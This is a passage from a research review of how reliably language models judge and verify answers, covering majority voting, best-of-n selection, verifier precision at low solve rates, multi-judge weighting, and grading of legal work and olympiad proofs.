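Both kinds of training made the model much stricter, but neither made it better at separating correct proofs from wrong ones by this measure. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the retrained versions, because the researchers chose the proofs using those versions' own scores, and many were hard for those versions to judge. The labels came from a jury of three other companies' models, not from people.

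Strictness was still useful in this system, where a wrong acceptance ended the search but a wrong rejection only delayed it. But it did not remove the errors that models share. The system's verifiers and the outside jury both estimated its IMO score at about 32, because they overscored two solutions that earned one point each from the official graders.

A verifier also needs to improve along with the model it judges. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that when the researchers stopped training the verifier, solving continued to improve but the verifier's error rate rose. When they trained both together, verification errors fell and solving improved more on all five benchmarks. This fits Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding that stronger models' errors are harder to catch.

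### Larger models and repeated self-training

The experiments above start with models already pretrained on large amounts of text. Song and colleagues studied how pretraining itself affects a model's ability to judge answers. They had models of different sizes filter their own answers to school arithmetic and competition mathematics problems. When the models reasoned before scoring each answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computing used in pretraining. The smallest models gained nothing from filtering, although they could solve some of the problems.

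The relative gap appeared to grow roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing, so each doubling of computing would add about the same amount to the gap. Song and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture because each model family contains just a few models. The unadjusted filtering gain showed no such trend, probably because larger models also make fewer errors for filtering to remove.

Song and colleagues had models of different sizes judge one another's answers, to separate skill at judging from how hard the errors are to detect. On school arithmetic, Qwen-2 72B raised accuracy by 21.6 points when it filtered the answers of the 0.5-billion-parameter version, but by only 2.3 points when it filtered its own. When the smaller model filtered the larger one's answers, accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

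If a model can pick out its better answers, it can train on them and repeat the process. Song and colleagues tried this with Qwen-1.5 models on school arithmetic. The filtering gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size they tried. Part of the first-round improvement was superficial, because the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had just learned to put their answers in the required format.

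Self-training stalls because a model trained on the answers it accepted mostly writes answers that it would accept, so its next round of judging rejects few of them and gives it little new to learn from. Without outside information, it can't tell which of the accepted answers are wrong.

The answers also became less varied. Coverage rose for small batches of candidates but fell for large ones, which suggests that the model was losing rare correct answers. For example, suppose 5% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, and it accepts 40% of those but 60% of the wrong ones. If each round of training exactly reproduces the mix of accepted answers, only 1.5% of attempts will be correct after three rounds. The chance of finding a correct answer among 64 attempts falls from 96% to 63%. On easier problems, where the model accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, the same process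 raises accuracy.

A more extreme case is the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed when they rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. They found that a small set of problems with trusted answers was enough to show when to stop training. *CoVerRL* (2026) tries to avoid the collapse without trusted answers by training the model as a verifier at the same time and using its verdicts to filter out majority answers that are probably wrong. This should help if the verifier detects errors that the majority shares, but the labels used to train it also come from the model's answers.

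### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

Davidson and colleagues showed in experiments that a model can recognize a fact before it can recall it. For trivia, where filtering gained almost nothing, Song and colleagues argued instead that a model either knows a fact or doesn't.

Davidson and colleagues taught 150 invented facts to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training text stated each fact in ten different ways and never posed it as a question. After each pass through the text, they asked the models to supply the answers, confirm right answers and reject wrong ones. They asked both "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?", so that a model couldn't score well just by agreeing.

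All eight models learned to recognize correct answers before they could recall them. At one stage they could judge answers well above chance but recall almost none. With more training, recall usually caught up, although one small model, Phi-4 Mini, never closed the gap. The standard measure of training progress, which tracks how well the model predicts the text, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

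Recognition also lasted longer than recall. When the researchers continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined gradually and then leveled off. Recognition declined less in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts.

When the researchers changed the answer in every training sentence, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as correct, because nothing in the new text stated that the old one was wrong. Real updates often leave this out too. For example, an announcement of a new chief executive rarely lists all the older statements it makes false.

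Current commercial models show a similar progression with real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recognize nor recall the facts with the least coverage. They could recognize but not recall facts with more coverage, and they could do both for facts with the most. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled 50% of the scores, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. Corrected for guessing, its score was 0.68 for judging and about 0.50 for recall.

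The overall advantage of recognition over recall is much smaller after correcting for guessing. Across all three subjects, GPT-5.4 recalled 45% of the answers and judged 73% correctly. But a model that knew 46% of the answers and guessed the rest would also judge 73% correctly. Guessing could likewise account for the gap between the largest Gemini model's scores of 65% and 83%. Recognition clearly comes before recall for some facts, but these averages don't show that the models recognize many more facts than they can recall.

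### Why the trivia results differ

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the trivia questions in the earlier study covered well-known facts, which models could both recall and recognize. This can't be the full explanation, because even the largest Qwen-2 model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The questions it missed would have to be mostly about facts that the models could not recognize either.

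A difference in design may matter more. Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues gave models answers to judge. If a model never produces a fact, filtering its own answers won't help, even if it would recognize the fact when someone else supplied it. A model also finds its own wrong answers plausible, so it probably has more trouble rejecting them than answers altered by a researcher.

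The models and questions also differed. Song and colleagues used models without instruction training and, in their main trivia results, took the verdict from the probability of the word "Correct". Davidson and colleagues used instruction-trained models that reasoned before answering. Jiang and colleagues found only two significant gains from filtering, both on trivia questions. To find out which differences matter, researchers could teach one model invented facts and, as it learns them, have it judge both its own answers and supplied answers to the same questions about those facts.

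Many facts in specialist subjects appear in only a few documents, so models may often be at the stage where they can recognize an answer but not recall it. An engineer with two possible values for the strength of an unusual alloy might then do better to ask whether each value is correct than to ask for the strength directly. If the error rates were the same as for the 2013 basketball games and the two verdicts were independent, the model would accept only the right value 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. This method works only if one of the engineer's two values is right.

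Revised standards are riskier because a model may confirm either the old or the new figure. This could happen if a new edition of a design code lowers a permitted load but few documents mention that the old limit no longer applies. Davidson and colleagues tested current models for such confusion using weekly music charts. The models were less likely to reject a song that had held the same chart position in a neighboring week than a random song from the top ten. For Gemini 3 Flash, however, songs from later weeks caused about as much confusion as songs from earlier ones, so the model may have been unsure about dates rather than retaining an outdated answer.

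More reasoning did not make up for missing facts. When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, its recall stayed at 45%. The model accepted more of the correct statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer of the false ones (61%, down from 64%).

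## Choosing among many candidates with an imperfect judge

Even without further training, a model can produce right answers to more questions if it attempts each one many times. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, gets 27% of its attempts right on 128 competition problems. With 10,000 attempts at each problem, it produces at least one correct answer to 98% of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates that ten attempts at each would produce a correct answer to 96% of the problems if all were equally hard. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

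A user needs one answer, though, and the most common answer is right only about 43% of the time on these problems, no matter how many candidates the model writes. The usual alternatives are to pick the candidate that a verifier scores highest, or to keep sampling until a verifier accepts one.

### Taking a majority vote

Voting needs no verifier. The software extracts the final answer from each candidate and returns the most common one. This works when the wrong answers vary. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and no single wrong answer gets more than 10%, a large enough vote will almost always be right. But if 40% of attempts make the same mistake, a large vote will almost always return that mistake, even though the right answer is among the candidates.

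Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, as the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. They tested this on 500 competition problems, with 256 attempts per problem by a very small Llama model. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but voting leveled off at 45% accuracy after about 64 attempts. The model got more than half its attempts right on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came on problems where the model was usually wrong but its wrong answers rarely matched.

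*DIANOIA* (2026) is more pessimistic, claiming that voting amplifies errors whenever the solve rate is below 50%. Its formula requires the right answer to win a majority, which Bay and Yearick's data show is often unnecessary. The paper also identifies a more serious problem for technical work, that correct programs can differ in their text and so split the vote. Voting among five candidates gained only 2 points on a set of basic programming tasks. Proofs have the same problem, since two correct proofs of a theorem may share almost no lines.

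Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a wrong answer more likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), two small models answered each of 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark 64 times. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. The average rose because large gains on a few questions outweighed small losses on most. Voting therefore still makes sense for someone who cares only about the total, but agreement among the candidates was a poor guide to which answers to trust. On the questions where a model's candidates agreed most, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B, which is barely better than guessing among four options.

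Reasoning models make fewer errors, but their errors match more often, which makes them harder to outvote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models whose written reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else. In all ten comparisons, two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model on competition mathematics, the rate rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly canceled out, so relative to the room for improvement, voting helped about as much with reasoning on as with it off.

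Asking different models doesn't always produce different errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) explains when shared errors matter. If they never make the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right, voting still converges on the truth, only more slowly. If they do so on 10% of questions, the vote will still get 10% wrong, no matter how many voters there are.

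### Picking the highest score

In *best-of-n* selection, a verifier scores n candidates and the software returns the highest-scoring one. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a model to write out a check of a solution and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct. The score was the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separate checks. Selecting by this score raised the share of school arithmetic problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

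One of those problems involved two streaming services that cost $10 each, and the candidate solution overlooked the word "each". A standard scoring model, which outputs a number without writing out any verification, gave the solution 0.999 out of 1, while the new verifier gave it 0.0015.

That solution also shows how best-of-n fails. If a verifier scores one persuasive wrong solution at 0.999 and every correct one at 0.98, best-of-n selects the wrong one. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one will score well because of a weakness in the verifier, even without any attempt to exploit it.

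Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculate how much a weak judge loses in a simplified case. They assume that the candidates' true quality and the judge's scores both follow bell curves, measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of ρ between them. Then

expected quality of the chosen candidate = ρ × expected highest score

This holds because each candidate's quality can be split into ρ times its score and a remainder unrelated to the score. The remainder averages zero, and choosing by score doesn't change that average. A perfect judge has a ρ of 1, so a judge with a ρ of 0.5 achieves half the improvement a perfect judge would from the same number of candidates. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates, it achieved 50.2% of that improvement. It would need nearly 3,000 candidates to match a perfect judge choosing among 16.

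The simulation used the same assumptions as the formula, so it confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about real judges. Reddy M and Karmakar's other experiments show how far results can depart from the formula. In an artificial programming task, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 32% of a perfect judge's result at 4,096 candidates. Language models judging real programs had a correlation of 0.12 but achieved 74% with 32 candidates. Best-of-n depends on whether the highest scores go to good candidates, and an overall correlation measures this badly.

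More candidates can make the choice worse. In a simpler version of the artificial task, a learned judge chose better programs as the number of candidates rose to about 512, then worse ones beyond that. With 2,048 candidates, the program the judge chose produced the right output on 10% of test inputs, compared with 83% for a program chosen by running all the candidates. In the larger version, the judge's choices stopped improving but did not get worse.

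### Sampling until something passes

Another method is to draw candidates one at a time and stop when the verifier accepts one. This works for proofs and programs as well as short answers, and it can return nothing if every candidate fails. How much to trust an accepted answer depends on the verifier's precision, which depends heavily on the solve rate.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, which is better than most of the verifiers described so far. Among 10,000 candidates from a model with a 60% solve rate, 6,000 are correct, and the judge accepts 5,400 of them. It also accepts 400 of the 4,000 wrong ones, so its precision is 5,400/5,800, or 93%.

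If the model solves a harder problem only 1% of the time, 100 of 10,000 candidates are right, and the same judge accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 990 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so its precision is 90/1,080, or about 8%.

The calculation is simpler in odds:

odds that an accepted candidate is right = odds before judging × TPR/FPR

When this judge accepts a candidate, the odds that the candidate is right increase by a factor of nine. At a 60% solve rate they rise from 1.5:1 to 13.5:1, but at a 1% solve rate they rise only from 1:99 to 1:11. The table shows the precision of a judge that accepts 90% of right candidates, for different solve rates and false positive rates.

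| Solve rate | Accepts 10% of wrong candidates | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93.1% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |

For accepted answers to be 93% reliable at a 1% solve rate, the judge could accept only about one wrong candidate in 1,500.

Drawing more candidates doesn't help. Iyengar gives the chance of ending up with a correct answer after at most N candidates as

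chance of a correct answer = precision × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

where s is the share of candidates the judge accepts. The second factor is the chance that anything passes, and it rises toward 1 as N grows, but precision stays the same. In the hard case, s is 10.8%. After 40 candidates there is a 99% chance that something has passed, but only an 8.2% chance that it is right, and this can never exceed 8.3%. With 500 candidates, coverage is above 99%. The judge would accept about 54 of them, of which four or five would be right.

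The judge still helps an expert who can check its choices, because they would have to read about 12 accepted candidates to find a correct one, instead of 100 unfiltered ones. But a user who can't check them would be relying on an answer that is probably wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that language models tend to reject more correct answers on harder problems, so the real figure could be even lower than 8%.

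Asking several judges would help a lot if their errors were independent. If three such judges all had to accept a candidate, precision at a 1% solve rate would rise from 8% to 88%, but 27% of the right candidates would be rejected. Real judges often make the same errors. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine calls, using eight language models as judges. On competition mathematics, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 50.7% to 53.4% with the extra calls, the share of right answers accepted rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, and final accuracy barely changed. On GPQA science questions, the extra calls reduced the share of wrong answers accepted and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

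Iyengar proves that, for a given problem, extra calls lower precision exactly when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. This happens when most of the judges accept the same wrong answers. The user needs some trusted answers to tell whether it is happening.

### What wrong acceptances cost

Programmers commonly accept or reject code using unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected one. In *Inference Scaling FLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests from two programming benchmarks as the verifier and much larger sets of tests to decide which programs were actually correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also rounded every number down to a whole number, but it passed because the original tests contained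 only whole numbers.

For many of the weaker models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Such a model can't match GPT-4o's accuracy by making more attempts, because the additional programs that pass are no more likely to be correct.

Stroebl and colleagues found higher false positive rates in weaker models, but Iyengar found the opposite on one of the same benchmarks, where the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The results are compatible because Stroebl's team uses "false positive rate" for the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, while Iyengar uses it for the share of *wrong* programs that the tests accept. If GPT-4o solved 85% of tasks and Vicuna 10%, about 5% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's, because GPT-4o writes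 far fewer wrong programs.

Stroebl and colleagues then scored a correct program as 1 point, no program as 0, and a wrong program as a loss. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. Programs for easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where the solve rate is low and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

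If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, using an accepted answer helps on average only when precision is above c/(1 + c). When c is 4, that threshold is 80%. At 8% precision, using the answer helps on average only if a wrong answer does less than about one-eleventh as much harm as a right one does good, which is rarely true in engineering or medicine.

Rejecting candidates can also lower the success rate. Iyengar examined AI agents fixing faults in real software, with a language model judging their fixes. When the agents made only one attempt at each fault, filtering reduced the share fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge discarded some good fixes and had nothing to replace them with. With more attempts to choose from, stricter filtering worked better.

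These programming benchmarks are simple and the models in Stroebl and colleagues' study are old, so the exact numbers will have changed. But the ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to any model whose verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers.

### Models picking from their own answers

In a more recent test, *The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, ICML 2026) had GPT-5.4-mini write eight solutions to each of 86 problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and then choose among them. At least one solution was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a correct one on only 41.9%. Its selection achieved 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt solved about 35% of the problems. Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43% of the possible improvement. Majority voting also failed to pick a correct solution every time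 one was available.

Accuracy rose by 3.5 points when a stronger model from another company chose the answer, and fell by 2.3 when a weaker one did. On 86 problems, that is three more solved and two fewer, so both changes could easily be chance. The main gap, 11 problems, is more convincing. Jain's conclusion that the gap widens as models get better at solving problems rests on a comparison of two models, which is very weak evidence for a trend.

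Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found that a second model can help detect wrong answers without being stronger than the first. They measured how improbable the second model found the first model's answer, rather than asking it for a verdict. On multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the second model found a wrong answer more improbable than a right one 73% of the time, averaged across pairs of models. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer 59% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The size of the second model's advantage at the task had no clear effect. On questions that required looking up a fact in a passage, however, the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better signal.

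Jain's judges had to find the right solution to a given problem, while Gorbett and Jana compared answers to different questions. A second model's surprise may help a user decide which answers to doubt, even if it can't identify the right answer to any one question.

### Weighting many weak judges

If no single judge is good enough, combining many of them may work better. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver that combines up to 33 open models, some trained to score answers and others simply prompted to judge them. Averaging their scores works poorly because some judges are much better than others. Weaver weights them, with very few trusted answers, in four steps:

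1. It converts each judge's scores into accept or reject, using a small labeled set to choose the thresholds. The set covers about 1% of the questions, typically five to ten.
2. It drops judges whose verdicts are too one-sided to be informative, such as those that accept nearly everything when only about half the candidates are right.
3. It estimates the remaining judges' true and false positive rates from how often each pair of them agrees.
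4. It uses these rates to calculate the probability that each candidate is correct, and picks the highest.

The third step can work without an answer key because Weaver assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Under that assumption, two judges agree more often than chance only if both are detecting correctness, so a judge that often agrees with the others gets more weight.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 candidates for each question in four mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks. Its first attempts were right 68.4% of the time on average. Majority voting scored 72.2%, and averaging the scores of ten leading scoring models scored 69.1%. Weaver scored 87.7%, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and coverage of 91.9%. They also trained a small model to reproduce Weaver's combined scores, which kept nearly all of the accuracy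 with a tiny fraction of the computation.

The largest gain, from 42.9% to 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, is also the least certain. In one of the team's own tests, Weaver scored 52.0% there when it kept all the judges, compared with 72.7% after dropping the one-sided ones. Iyengar later selected answers using the scores that Weaver's developers had released. Accuracy reached up to 93% on competition mathematics but only about 43% on GPQA, no better than a single attempt. Iyengar doesn't explain the difference, and the released scores may not come from the same version of the system.

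The assumption of independent errors could fail badly on subjects that all the judges misunderstand. Suppose five judges each accept 90% of right candidates and 30% of wrong ones, and the solve rate is 10%. If their errors are independent and all five accept a candidate, it has a 96% chance of being right. If they share misconceptions so completely that they always give the same verdict, the chance is only 25%, because the other four judges add no information. A formula that assumes independence gives 96% in both cases. Weaver's accuracy estimates could make this worse, because judges with the same misconception agree with one another and so appear more accurate than they are.

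A low average correlation between judges' scores across all candidates can hide agreement on the most persuasive errors. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between the larger judges' scores, which suggests that the judges are diverse. Yet in the Weaver data, a third of the wrong answers to competition mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of the eight language-model judges. If the judges' errors had been independent, this would have happened for at most about 15% of wrong answers.

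The handful of labeled questions is unlikely to reveal such a problem, especially if the misconception concerns a specialist topic that none of them covers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of extra judges partly to biases the judges share on hard examples. They also found that Weaver struggled on a set of olympiad problems where very few candidate answers were correct. On 72% of those problems, for example, Llama 3.1 8B got no more than 10% of its attempts right.

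## What happens in technical domains the model knows poorly

Models solve fewer problems in subjects that their training covered thinly. If their ability to judge answers fell even faster, checking would fail where users needed it most. A clean test would pose the same problems in a familiar subject and an unfamiliar one, and measure how well models solve problems and judge answers in each. Sharma and Chopra measured only solving, and found that models did far worse on their programming problems in obscure languages than in Python. Completing the test would require the same models to judge finished programs in both kinds of language.

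Most of the evidence is less direct and comes from questions the judge can't answer, work that only specialists can mark, long proofs and unsolved problems. Models have often judged answers better than chance on problems they rarely solved, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that the ability to judge declines faster than the ability to solve. But correct answers to such problems are rare, so even a fairly good judge can accept more wrong answers than correct ones.

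### Questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the same models answer questions and judge answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, such as how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts, and provided worked answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six models from 2024 answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer. Five of the models then judged the answers, including their own.

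The table gives each judge's agreement with the human markers as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It separates questions the judge had answered correctly from those it got wrong.

| Judge | Finance questions solved | κ on questions it could answer | κ on questions it could not answer | The same, with an expert's answer to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
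| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.3% | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 51.9% | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.3% | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 36.3% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

The judges did little better than chance on questions they could not answer. Giving them an expert's answer removed most of this shortfall. The questions and candidate answers stayed the same, so the judges' main problem was not knowing the right answer. Even the small Qwen model judged better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o did without one.

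Asking the judge to write its own reference answer first did not help. When GPT-4o chose between a right and a wrong answer to a question it had itself answered incorrectly, its κ was 0.30 with no reference, 0.16 with its own reference and 0.83 with an expert's.

A model can write the reference answer, as long as the answer is correct. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall agreement with people was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with an expert's answer, and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer, which experts had confirmed. It was 0.21 with an expert's answer that someone had altered to make it wrong. Using unchecked references is therefore risky. The older benchmark came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they used were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

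These figures allow a rough estimate of how both abilities would decline in a less familiar subject. Suppose GPT-4o moved from finance to a subject where it could answer only 20% of the questions, and its κ stayed the same on the questions it could answer and on those it couldn't. Its solve rate would drop by about 70%. Its average κ would drop by about 40%, from 0.36 to 0.22, though this is approximate because κ values don't strictly average. Its ability to judge answers would decline more slowly than its ability to solve problems, but it would start lower and end close to useless.

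Finance is well documented, and these questions were difficult rather than obscure. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a judge lacks the answer, whatever the reason. A judge might do even worse in a subject where it also misunderstood the terminology.

Grading short answers is nearly a solved problem when the model doing the grading has the correct answers. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 graded exam answers with the correct answers in its prompt. It agreed with a simple matching program on 99.31% of the 70,431 answers that the program could also grade.

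### Work that specialists mark

Having the correct answer helps a model less when it has to grade a long argument. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and its entrance exam requires candidates to write a judgment on a fictional case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three models on the 2025 exam. The official committee marked their judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments, using the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

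| Author of the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's mark for use of legal provisions | GPT-4o's mark for use of legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three texts. The models had misapplied real provisions and cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4.1 had also invented a legal issue that was not in the case. GPT-4o, grading the same texts, passed all three comfortably and hardly distinguished the best from the worst. Its marks for language were much closer to the committee's. It gave each text 8 out of 10, and the committee gave them 7, 7 and 3.

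The study is small. It covers three texts on one case, graded by GPT-4o, which was already an old model, and by examiners who knew that AI had written the texts. These limitations are unlikely to explain why GPT-4o and the examiners differed by 77 points on Bielik's judgment, which lacked basic parts of a ruling. But GPT-4o did not take the exam itself, so the study can't show whether it grades worse than it writes.

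The models were much better at finding facts in legal documents. In 101 real cases, GPT-4.1 was 98.6% accurate on average at yes-or-no questions such as whether the public body had received notice of the appeal. Someone can check each answer against a line in the file. Deciding whether a provision applies to a dispute takes legal judgment, and when GPT-4o graded answers on this, it gave marks that no examiner would have given.

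In law, the performance of model judges varies greatly with the form of the marking scheme they are given. *SoK* (2026), a survey of model graders in law, lists a US benchmark for which attorneys had broken each answer into yes-or-no requirements. Model judges agreed with the majority of three attorneys at a κ of 0.71 to 0.73, while individual attorneys agreed with each other at 0.64. This comparison slightly favors the models, because a majority verdict contains fewer mistakes than a single attorney's. On Korean bar-exam essays, where a model had written the marking scheme from an expert's solution, the model judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with attorneys' scores, and 0.7 on hard items.

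The survey also warns against taking agreement among models as evidence of accuracy. In a study of Brazilian magistrate exams, model judges ranked the answers almost identically, with an agreement score of 0.98 out of 1, but the study did not compare the judges with human examiners.

Graders can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, and two of the researchers graded them against official answers. The model accepted only about 3% of the answers the researchers considered wrong but rejected 15% of those they considered right, sometimes because an accurate answer left out detail. Specific questions with official answers leave much less room for persuasive but baseless arguments than full legal judgments do.

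Newer models have come closer to experts but still do worse. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 professionals wrote 413 business problems set in Europe, each with a checklist of what a good answer must include. Experts spent more than 4,000 hours marking answers from six current models. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the tasks. On a subset of 33 tasks, human experts' answers passed 92.4% of the time.

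DeepSeek v4-Pro marked the same answers with the same checklists and scoring guide, and ranked the six models in the same order as the experts. It credited Fable 5 with 61.0% of the checklist items, close to the experts' 61.9%, but it credited the weakest model, Mistral Large, with 27.2%, compared with the experts' 37.8%. Its scores are therefore reasonable for ranking models but poor for measuring how good a weak model's answers are.

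DeepSeek's rankings also agreed with individual experts' rankings more closely than the experts' rankings agreed with one another. That doesn't make DeepSeek the better judge, because experts differ partly through random variation in their marking, and a more consistent marker can correlate well with all of them while making systematic errors of its own. DeepSeek did not attempt the tasks, so this study too provides no comparison between solving and judging.

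### Long proofs

Even in a well-known subject like olympiad mathematics, a new problem can be unfamiliar. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* found that o3 earned 52.4% of the available marks for proofs on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad but only 15.1% on newly written problems. Grok 4 Heavy's score fell from 76.2% to 11.1%. The new problems may also have been harder, though the score of a more specialized version of Gemini fell only from 69.0% to 61.1%.

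The same study tested how well models grade proofs without a reference solution or marking guide. Human experts had scored each proof from 0 to 7, and the researchers sorted the scores into four categories: correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. The models had to name the category. Five of them have scores for both abilities:

| Model (2025) | Proof-writing, basic problems | Proof-writing, advanced problems | Right category when grading | Average grading error |
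|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 37.6% | 11.4% | 47.3% | 25.2% |
| o3 | 54.8% | 20.5% | 54.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | 17.6% | 44.3% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 83.8% | 37.6% | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 89.0% | 65.7% | 50.2% | 18.4% |

Gemini Deep Think earned almost six times as many marks as o4-mini on the advanced problems, but when grading proofs it chose the right category only slightly more often. Its average grading error was the smallest, though even a perfect grader would have an average error of 3.9% because it could give only four different marks. Great skill at writing proofs therefore brought some skill at grading them, but much less than one would expect of a person who wrote proofs that well.

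A separate grading program with reference solutions and marking guides seemed to do far better. Its average scores for 14 models correlated with the experts' scores at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But each average covered 30 problems, so grading mistakes on individual proofs could cancel out, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reference solutions. The program still missed some high-level logical errors and marked down some unusual but correct proofs.

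*Hyperagents* (2026) found that this program tended to grade intermediate cases as either correct or incorrect. It graded 98 almost-correct proofs as correct and 27 as incorrect. An automatically developed successor graded only 70 almost-correct proofs as correct and was about 4 points more accurate overall, but it recognized fewer of the fully correct proofs. Users most need a grader to catch almost-correct proofs, because these contain few obvious faults.

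Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) obtained much higher scores with a simpler question in *Hard2Verify*. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which required open-ended arguments instead of a short answer. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, followed from an earlier mistake or relied on a result without justifying it. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct.

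GPT-5 was the best of 29 judges, with a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on whole solutions. Naik and colleagues later measured a similar 87.7% for their best judge on a different set of proofs. Scores for four-category grading are well below both, partly because of the format. o3 took both tests, and its scores, corrected for evenly spread guesses, were 0.66 on whole solutions here and 0.39 on four-category grading. The rest of the gap is probably due in part to the difficulty of telling a nearly complete proof from a complete one.

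Weak judges failed by approving almost everything. GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of correct steps but rejected only 14% of wrong ones. These rates are calculated from their ordinary average and harmonic mean, which Pandit and colleagues report. A 72-billion-parameter judge trained for mathematics scored 78.3 at finding the first error in an older set of mostly easier solutions, but 37.3 on Pandit and colleagues' set.

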